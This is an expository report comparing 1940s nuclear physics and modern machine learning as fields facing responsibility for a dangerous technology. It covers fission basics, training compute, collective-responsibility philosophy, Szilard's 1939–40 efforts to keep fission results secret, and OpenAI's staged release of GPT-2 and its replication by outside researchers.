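# 1940s Nuclear Physics and Modern Machine Learning Compared as Fields Responsible for a Powerful Technology

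## Why the structure of a field affects what its members can answer for

Nuclear physicists in the 1940s and machine learning researchers in the 2020s came to think that their work might endanger very large numbers of people. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with fission bombs. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It reached a mass public in late 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot made by OpenAI. Comparisons with the bomb soon followed. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a precedent before the US Senate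 in May 2023, and that hundreds of experts signed a statement ranking the control of AI alongside the prevention of nuclear war.

Most comparisons of nuclear physics and machine learning concern the technologies, but one can also compare the fields by who belongs to them, what they publish, who pays and commands the researchers, which material they need, and how they organise politically. These features affect responsibility because they affect what researchers can do about their own work. In this report, a responsibility mechanism is any arrangement by which a field, its members or its owners answer for, limit or steer what their work makes possible. Examples include a promise to withhold a paper, a law, an inspection and a strike.

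### Fission and the bomb

When a neutron enters a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases two or three neutrons and tens of millions of times the energy an atom releases in burning. If those neutrons split other nuclei, whose neutrons split still more, the result is a chain reaction.

Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A single fission then leads to $k^g$ fissions in generation $g$. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1, runs steadily if $k$ is exactly 1, as in a reactor, and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1. With $k = 2$, eighty generations split a total of about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ nuclei, nearly all those in a kilogram of uranium-235. In bomb metal this takes less than a millionth of a second.

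Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them down without splitting. A reactor can use a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so a large enough pile of natural uranium with a moderator can sustain a chain reaction. But slow neutrons take longer to get from one fission to the next, so in a bomb the uranium would heat up and blow itself apart before much of it had reacted.

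A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons and a lump of metal in which most nuclei will split when a fast neutron hits them. The lump must also be big enough that not too many neutrons escape through its surface. Two substances, called fissile materials, will serve: uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Getting uranium-235 requires enrichment, or raising its share in the uranium, which is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than one per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps, and chemists can separate it from the uranium because it is a different element. A physicist could learn these principles from journals, but producing the material required factories.

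### Training, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the model weights. At first the weights are random. In training, a program feeds the function a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the word that actually follows, and works out in which direction each weight would have to move to make the error smaller. Then it moves them all slightly:

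$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which it grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The program repeats this over a very large body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want.

Training a model takes computing power, called compute, which researchers count in chips or in single arithmetical operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives roughly $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would take 47 years to do them, and a thousand such chips would take about 17 days.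 The largest models need far more compute, which is why only a few companies, the frontier laboratories, train them. The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time as researchers find better methods, which is called algorithmic progress.

A model is much easier to copy and run than to train. At two bytes per weight, the 70 billion weights in the example take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk, and running the model takes only about $2N$ operations per token. Anyone with a copy can run it, train it further, and remove restrictions that the developer built in. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Plutonium can't be copied, so a thief who takes a kilogram has only that kilogram, and the owner no longer has it.

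### Held's bystanders

Collective responsibility is responsibility that a group bears as a group, even where no single member is at fault. Philosophers dispute whether it exists. Some critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) hold that only individuals can form intentions and make choices, so only individuals can deserve blame. Defenders mostly answer by pointing to organised groups. One of them, Peter French, picks out groups that have a procedure for deciding what to do, enforce standards of conduct on their members, and give people defined roles with defined powers. Corporations and armies have all of these. A research field as such has at most traces of them, since nobody can make decisions on behalf of physics.

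In her 1970 article *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, the American philosopher Virginia Held described strangers in a subway car who watch one person attack another. The passengers do not belong to a common group, but two or more of them acting together could very probably subdue the attacker without serious injury to themselves. Held thought that we would blame the passengers as a group if they did nothing.

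Held attached conditions to her argument. Doan's *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency* quotes the central one, that the action called for must be "obvious to the reasonable person", and its expected outcome must also be clearly favourable. Held then extended the argument to situations in which people can see that something has to be done but not what. Their duty then is to organise themselves into a group that can decide. They are not to blame for failing to take the right action, since nobody knew which it was, but they may still be to blame for failing to organise.

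Held also required that people be aware of the nature of their actions to be responsible for them. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) retells her example. Someone who throws an explosive through a window is responsible for the death of the person inside, even if they didn't know anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell that a stranger has secretly wired to a bomb is not. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was roughly in the doorbell ringer's position in 1934, when it bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some nuclei without recognising it. After the fission papers of early 1939, physicists no longer had that excuse, though it was still far from obvious what they ought to do.

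Stanley Bates objected in 1971 that the strangers in Held's subway car are less random than she makes out, because they face the same problem and can talk to one another. *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson 2007) raises a related problem about who belongs to the group. If any two people could have lifted a girder off a trapped man, then every pair who did not lift it is equally a cause of his death, and there is no limit to the number of such pairs. Petersson would blame only people who knowingly failed to help when they could have, and who saw themselves as part of a unit that could act. A few laboratories whose heads write to each other might meet this test. It is much less clear that a field spread over many countries and companies would, when most of its members have never met and anyone with a computer can join.

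In another case, one passenger does appeal to the others, but they look away and the victim is hurt. According to Held, every member of a responsible collection is responsible, though in different proportions. Schmid finds this implausible because the passenger did all she could and deserves no blame, even though she belongs to the group that failed. He concludes that the failure is still collective, but only those who refused are to blame. This seems right, and it applies to any scientist who proposes restraint but gets no support.

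Doan's own, more basic objection is that Held's case and the many later ones modelled on it all have a helpless victim, innocent bystanders and a single action that is sure to work, while climate change has none of these features. Doan argues that if people are responsible only once a solution is clear, nobody ever has a duty to help find one. Held's second step partly answers this, because it makes people answerable for not organising when the remedy is unknown. But it still assumes that the need for some action is obvious, and AI researchers disagree about whether action is needed. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, adds a more modest duty that does not require certainty. People who might be able to prevent a harm together must first find out whether they can. If they can, each must do their part, and if they cannot, each should try to create the conditions for acting jointly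 or help in some other way. Schwenkenbecher thinks that full joint duties among strangers are rare.

These arguments show why the structure of a research field matters. Its size affects whether members can reach one another and agree. Openly published results make it hard for them to plead ignorance of where the work is heading, but also allow any reader to continue it alone. Funding often determines who can decide. A general or a chief executive can halt a project that a thousand independent professors could not, and the researchers under them may then have little left to decide except whether to stay. If the work depends on a scarce material, an outside authority can count, ration or refuse it.

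### Four working questions

Asking the same questions about each mechanism helps in comparing ones as different as a secrecy pact and a mining monopoly. The four questions below are this report's own, and none of the philosophers above proposes them as a set.

1. Whose agreement does it need?
2. Can a breach be seen?
3. Can one outsider undo it?
4. Who can enforce it?

A rescue in a subway car needs only two or three passengers to agree. Everyone can see who stays seated, and a passenger who refuses to help doesn't undo what the others achieve. Nobody can compel anyone, but that matters less when so few people are needed. It is harder for several laboratories to keep a result out of print, because every laboratory able to obtain the result has to consent. If one of them openly breaks the agreement, everybody finds out, but by then the result is public. A laboratory that never joined can do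 the same damage with a single paper. Editors, employers or a government would have to enforce the agreement, and a government's power generally stops at its border.

### What researchers have drawn from nuclear history

Many works already draw on nuclear history for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of them. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only argue for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

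These criteria help show how scholars have used the analogy, but they are less suited to testing whether it misleads, because nearly everyone in the sample had already decided that nuclear history was worth learning from. The sample also leans towards later institutions. Hatz sorts the works into four areas: the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She names only three studies of the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, one of them on the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to promote secrecy.

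The differences listed in the paper are familiar but important. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is software, which is hard to detect and monitor, and it changes fast. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. There is also no agreement about the dangers of AI comparable to the response after Hiroshima. Several of these differences affect the working questions. For instance, breaches are harder to see because AI is software, and the larger role of private firms means more parties must agree.

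Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, accepts that industry now plays a much larger part, but she thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, and several people involved in the early years believed that they could not prevent the spread anyway. Governments also had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. If she is right, some of the contrast with AI comes from comparing an unsettled present with a past whose outcome we know.

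Hatz's main claim is that the analogy has at least three uses that do not require the two technologies to be alike. First, it supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side dares strike because both would perish, into a scheme in which rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Second, it supplies warnings, including through differences between the domains. If inspection worked for uranium because uranium is a physical substance, it may not work for software, so several authors have turned to chips as the closest thing AI has to uranium. Third, it widens the range of proposals that people will discuss seriously. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan before the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials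 and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, but its history makes it harder to dismiss a similarly drastic proposal for AI as unthinkable.

The third use seems the weakest guide to action, since statesmen's past interest in an idea is no evidence that it would work. The second is more useful, but it depends on knowing why a past measure failed, which often nobody can establish. Hatz repeats a warning from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, that there is only one such case and the surviving record may be biased. They attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In another study in the review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Without a second attempt to compare, it is hard to tell whether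 the terms were at fault, in which case a fairer plan might have succeeded, or the Cold War was, in which case probably no plan would have.

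## The attempt to keep fission results secret, 1939 to 1940

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association that anyone who spoke of using atomic energy with existing means was talking moonshine. The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin earlier that year after Hitler came to power. Szilard soon realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He knew of no such element, but he began to worry about the consequences. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how he filed British patents from the spring of 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the Admiralty, so that nobody could read it and build a weapon. A secret patent could not stop other people from having the same idea, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau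 had it in 1934, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

In 1935 Szilard turned to his colleagues. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, gives the fullest account of his campaign. Szilard told one professor that his ideas might cause an industrial revolution but could cause a disaster first, and that preventing the disaster would take something like a conspiracy of the scientists in the field. He then wrote to Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, to suggest an agreement under which nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share results in the dangerous area only with each other. Szilard predicted that many people would think any action premature until it was too late to act.

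Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patents. Above all, they disliked secrecy because they thought science depended on open criticism. Even those who felt most strongly that scientists were responsible for the consequences of their discoveries shared this view. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic masses had shown how much energy nuclei contain, had expressed it rudely in 1922, as Badash and colleagues relate. After a newspaper suggested suppressing any results that might help to release atomic energy, he compared the idea to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food.

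By the end of 1938 Szilard had nearly given up too. Indium, one of his more promising elements, had turned out to be useless, and he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. On 26 January 1939, just after he read the fission paper from Berlin, he cabled London to disregard the letter.

### Letters to Paris

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had brought the news of fission to the United States that month. He tried to keep it quiet until Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who had worked out what the Berlin experiment meant, could publish their explanation. The news got out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January, but Stuewer (1985), in *Bringing the News of Fission to America*, still credits Bohr with protecting Meitner and Frisch's priority. Physicists were therefore used to keeping secrets for a few weeks to settle who came first, but Szilard wanted them to keep quiet for other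 people's safety, perhaps for years.

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy and just arrived at Columbia University in New York. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions. Another Columbia physicist, John Dunning, wrote in his laboratory notebook on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep its work "rigorously quiet" because of the international implications. But Bohr and Fermi had announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington the day before.

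Szilard was also concerned about Frédéric Joliot, the Nobel laureate who led the main French group. The two already knew each other, and Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of his high-voltage laboratory in Paris for an experiment. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to warn him that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible and might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. Szilard said he would cable Joliot if they decided on anything.

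The letter was timid for a man with such strong views. Szilard presented it as a precaution, to help Joliot understand a cable that might never come, and did not ask him to hold anything back in the meantime. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski waited some weeks for the cable. When none came, they concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, so they "simply published," as Kowarski recalled.

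Their note came out in *Nature* in mid-March and showed that fission does release neutrons. It did not yet say how many, and a great deal depended on that. Let $\nu$ be the average number of neutrons released per fission, and $p$ the share of them that go on to split another nucleus. Then

$$k = \nu p$$

and a chain reaction needs $p$ to be at least $1/\nu$. If $\nu$ is 2, half the neutrons must find another nucleus to split, even though some are always lost. If $\nu$ is 3.5, only 29 per cent need to. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent.

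The Columbia physicists had by then made their own measurements and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They were just finishing their papers when German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and they posted the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi and pressed him to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was a basic part of scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

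Then the French note reached New York. Fermi saw no point in withholding what the French had already published. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that Columbia could put pressure on the French by staying silent, because it would know Joliot's results while Joliot would not know Columbia's. They agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group's affairs, and he did not decide right away.

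Szilard and his friends used the delay to organise. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, knew Halban well, so on 31 March he sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. They proposed that physicists submit papers to journals as usual, but that the journals delay printing them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan added a way of protecting priority to Szilard's 1935 scheme, since a journal's date of receipt would show who had been first. The exchange of manuscripts also gave laboratories a selfish reason to join. Weisskopf later said, "We knew this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try."

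The response was better than he had feared. In early April 1939 the parties stood roughly as follows.

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Columbia (Fermi, Szilard and others) | Holding back papers until Pegram decided |
| Carnegie Institution, Washington (Merle Tuve, Richard Roberts) | Promised to withhold future papers |
| University of Illinois (Maurice Goldhaber) | In touch with the organisers |
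| Berkeley (Ernest Lawrence) | Probably knew of the plan |
| Copenhagen (Bohr) | Doubted that it would work, but agreed to go along |
| Britain (Patrick Blackett, John Cockcroft) | Promised support; *Nature* and the Royal Society seemed likely to cooperate |
| *Physical Review* (its editor, John Tate) | Ready to put authors in touch with the organisers |
| Paris (Joliot, Halban, Kowarski) | Undecided |
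| Laboratories in Germany and the Soviet Union | Nobody had asked them |

### Why the French refused

Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. His group also thought nuclear power was much closer than a weapon, and they might have trouble raising money to develop it if somebody else published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would stick to an unprecedented pact, especially one proposed, as far as they knew, only by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. Even if everyone complied, they doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans and the Soviets, who surely already knew that chain reactions mattered.

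The French also thought the secret was out. They cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had told the press about Roberts's work in February. This was a misunderstanding. Roberts had found delayed neutrons, which come from the fragments some seconds after a fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. But the agency had wrongly reported in March that the French result merely confirmed his. Szilard cabled at once to explain that Roberts's paper was harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

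Joliot gave his reasons more fully in a letter of 19 April. He assured Szilard that he had been among the first to understand the case for delay and that he supported an understanding in principle. But to be effective, he wrote, it would have to cover every laboratory capable of taking up the question. This was a serious objection that no version of Szilard's plan could have met. The plan was meant to keep results from Germany, so it had to exclude German laboratories, which were capable of doing the work themselves.

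As Ord points out, Fermi and Joliot both stood to gain from publishing, which makes their appeals to principle a little less impressive. But they also had good reason to think that a bomb was far off. In the spring of 1939, physicists were imagining a device made of tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". Even Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat might carry it. The case therefore did not meet Held's condition that the necessary action be obvious. Her weaker duty to organise fits better, and Szilard's friends had done a good deal to carry it out.

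Pegram did not know how far they had got. After the French reply he decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

### How many laboratories mattered

Nuclear physics was a small, fast-moving field. In January 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton published a review of the fission literature that cited nearly a hundred papers, almost all from the previous twelve months. Small teams wrote most of them, and the same names recur, so there were perhaps one to two hundred authors in all. In 1983, when Badash and colleagues began surveying scientists active in 1939 about how they had reacted, they sent questionnaires to 70 people, most of whom had published on fission.

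The number of these people who had to agree to secrecy depended on the result. Fission itself was easy to confirm once a physicist knew what to look for. Luis Alvarez of Berkeley read about it in a newspaper and the next day detected the large electrical pulses from splitting nuclei. Within a few weeks of Frisch's first such experiment on 13 January, laboratories at Columbia, the Carnegie Institution, Johns Hopkins, Berkeley and Paris had all repeated it, and by then no pact could have kept fission secret.

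Finding the neutrons that fission releases was much harder, because physicists had to distinguish them from the many neutrons used to cause the fissions. This took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and only a few places had all three. Many good laboratories were busy with other work. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology, for example, heard about fission early but kept studying light elements. According to Weart, Columbia and Paris were the only groups doing this kind of experiment in early 1939, although both believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on it.

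That mistake probably did a lot of damage. If dozens of laboratories had been about to find the same neutrons, physicists who held back a paper would have lost the credit and delayed the news by a few weeks at most. Because only two were, an agreement between them could have delayed it longer, though nobody can say by how much. Dunning had seen at once in January that secondary neutrons would be the key to a chain reaction, and Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley took only minutes to suggest that fission should release some. Others would surely have made the measurement before long, possibly in Germany.

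### What the April paper set off

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the second French paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission at about 3.5. This estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The Columbia papers had appeared a week earlier with lower estimates, but European physicists apparently saw *Nature* first.

After Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner" in Göttingen, his superior Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. By 29 April the ministry had convened a conference of experts, which decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Separately, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. By the time war broke out in September, the German army had an office for nuclear research. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson alerted his government, and within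 days a minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to buy uranium from Belgium. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences around this time, perhaps for the same reason.

Weart calls the outcome a disastrous failure and says the attempt nearly succeeded, but whether the failure was disastrous is debatable. The French paper prompted German officials to act, probably months earlier than they would have otherwise. But it also prompted the British, whose work later revived a flagging American project. German physicists were publishing too. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, explained in an article available to readers in London and New York that a large enough mass of uranium could react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second and cause an exceedingly violent explosion.

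Szilard did not give up. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication later, as a "second line of defense".

### The second attempt, 1940

After war broke out in Europe in September 1939, French, German and British scientists withheld work on fission and on anything else of military interest, while American physicists went on publishing freely. In October, a letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt, drafted by Szilard, led to a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, but the committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

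In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a reactor would very probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

The next result was more important. Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that the absorption was extremely small. Graphite can serve as a moderator only if carbon absorbs very few neutrons, because a neutron has to bounce off carbon nuclei more than a hundred times before it is slow enough. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi, by Szilard's account, lost his temper and called the idea absurd. This time Pegram also asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

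In late May Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper in which he had worked out that a reactor should produce the element later named plutonium, and that it should be fissionable. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, and implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. No such effort existed yet, but Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

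The secrecy depended on Szilard knowing the right people and hearing about their work in time. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem, so they had not thought to keep it secret. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

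Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a better method a few weeks earlier. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he argued for censorship at a committee meeting of its research council. Some members were sceptical, but the council set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of the part dealing with uranium. He immediately wrote to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. He and his colleagues passed the papers round by post, released the harmless ones and kept the rest for a limited group of researchers. Within a few weeks this pre-publication review covered American fission research, and physicists ran it without government participation.

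Breit's plan worked mainly because of the war. He wrote his letters as the German army was defeating France, and Lawrence told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. The plan was also better designed than the 1939 attempt, which had needed a promise from each laboratory. Breit mostly needed the editors, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through John Tate's office at the *Physical Review*. A paper would now be reviewed even if its author had never heard of Szilard or did not see what the result meant, and an editor could enforce the review by not printing the paper. Breit also didn't need an agreement with Paris, since the war had already stopped the French from publishing, and the Germans took the city in mid-June.

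The review had no control over research abroad, and withholding papers could reveal that secret work was under way. Ord recounts that Soviet scientists noticed the names of well-known American physicists disappearing from the journals and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Szilard had seen similar signs in Germany, and wrote to Joliot in April 1940 that it was reportedly preventing publications on uranium and carrying on the work in secret.

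### Credit and careers

Withholding a paper hurts a junior physicist more than a famous one. Szilard seems to have learned this from the younger men at Columbia. After the government committee was formed, he wrote to Briggs that physicists who had not yet made a name should not have to make such a sacrifice without compensation, and he suggested a special fund to add to their university salaries. The Briggs committee did not take up the suggestion.

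Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, as a book or in some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Physicists could therefore reasonably hope to get credit later, although that could not help anyone who needed a job in 1941. The promise was largely kept. In 1946 the *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper on plutonium with its original date of receipt in May 1940.

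The arrangement suited a field in which the main reward was being first. It would have helped Joliot less, because he also wanted money to develop nuclear power and could not have shown a sponsor results he had agreed to hide.

### Did secrecy about graphite mislead Germany?

The strongest claim for Szilard's campaign is that it kept Fermi's carbon measurement out of print. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never got enough. Weart argues that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi's value had been published.

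The mistake was easy to make. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million atoms of carbon roughly double the absorption, and ordinary industrial graphite could easily contain that much. The British also got a bad result and learned of their error only when the Americans told them. A published value from Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize for his work with neutrons, would have given both groups a strong reason to retest their samples.

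Ord gives two facts that count against Weart. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. The Soviets did not pursue graphite either, because they assumed that the uranium and the moderator had to be mixed uniformly, which would have required enriched uranium. If German physicists overlooked one accurate figure in a leading American journal, they might have overlooked another. But a paper by Fermi would probably have been harder to overlook, because every nuclear physicist followed his work. Ord gives no reference for the Soviet paper, so it is hard to judge how prominent it was.

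The historian Mark Walker has suggested that the Germans chose heavy water over graphite because of cost. In his account, Hanle showed that impurities had spoiled the German measurement, and army officials then concluded that sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive, while heavy water from Norway looked affordable. If Walker is right, the people who made the choice already knew what they would have learned from Fermi's paper. Ord says that the Germans never discovered their error. His figures show, however, that heavy water could look attractive for other reasons, since a heavy-water reactor needs only one or two tonnes of uranium, against about 50 for a graphite one, and the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes of unusually pure graphite.

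Secrecy may have helped to keep Germany from correcting its mistake about graphite, but the evidence doesn't show that secrecy caused the mistake. The German measurement was wrong because the graphite was impure. Cost may have mattered more than physics, since even with good graphite, Germany would have needed money and labour that its government never committed.

Anyone who understood fission could reach Turner's conclusion by reasoning alone. By Ord's account, German physicists did so in July 1940, about two months after Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold his paper. The neptunium paper had come out in between and may have helped them. The carbon value, however, had to be measured, and a rival could get it wrong without knowing. If these two cases are any guide, withholding a difficult measurement can gain more time than withholding an idea.

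## Holding back machine-learning results, from GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. OpenAI had trained the model's 1.5 billion weights to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs, and OpenAI estimated that about half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable.

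OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automatically produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld GPT-2's weights, training code and data set, and published a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size. It did not try to hide the general method, arguing that the techniques were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

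OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to talk about the consequences. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Szilard had wanted a delay for similar reasons, but unlike OpenAI, which controlled the results it wanted to withhold, he had to persuade other people to hold back their work.

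### The stages of release

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and released a larger version of GPT-2. It released two more versions later. OpenAI initially reported slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models than those given below.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
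| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

Between stages the company looked for signs of misuse and asked outsiders to study the versions it had not yet released. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether anyone could detect its output.

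At each step, OpenAI considered, among other things, what others could already build. When it released the May version, it said that many groups were well able to train something similar. So the restriction applied mainly to what OpenAI's nearest imitators could not yet build, and it had to narrow as they caught up.

Detection might have made the restriction unnecessary, but it did not work well enough. OpenAI estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and existing ones reached the low to mid 90s. If machines wrote 100 of 10,000 texts, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of text would correctly flag 95 of the machine-written ones. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six alarms would be false.

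### Two students with a cloud account

For six months, other researchers followed OpenAI's example to a surprising degree. The company spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and as of 20 August none had released a full-size copy. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, adopted a similar staged release, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with its model Grover. A student using computing resources from Google also claimed to have reproduced GPT-2. According to *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), he withheld his model partly to help set a norm for later, more dangerous systems.

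OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." Part of the difficulty was practical. Laboratories had to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and OpenAI often did not know whom to approach inside another organisation, whereas Szilard had known whom to write to in Paris.

Within days of the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, released their own 1.5-billion-weight model for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they took the published code for Grover and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had withheld its data set but had explained that it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. The students collected such pages themselves, removed duplicates and very short documents,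 and trained on the rest. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated. The team had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers to clarify details.

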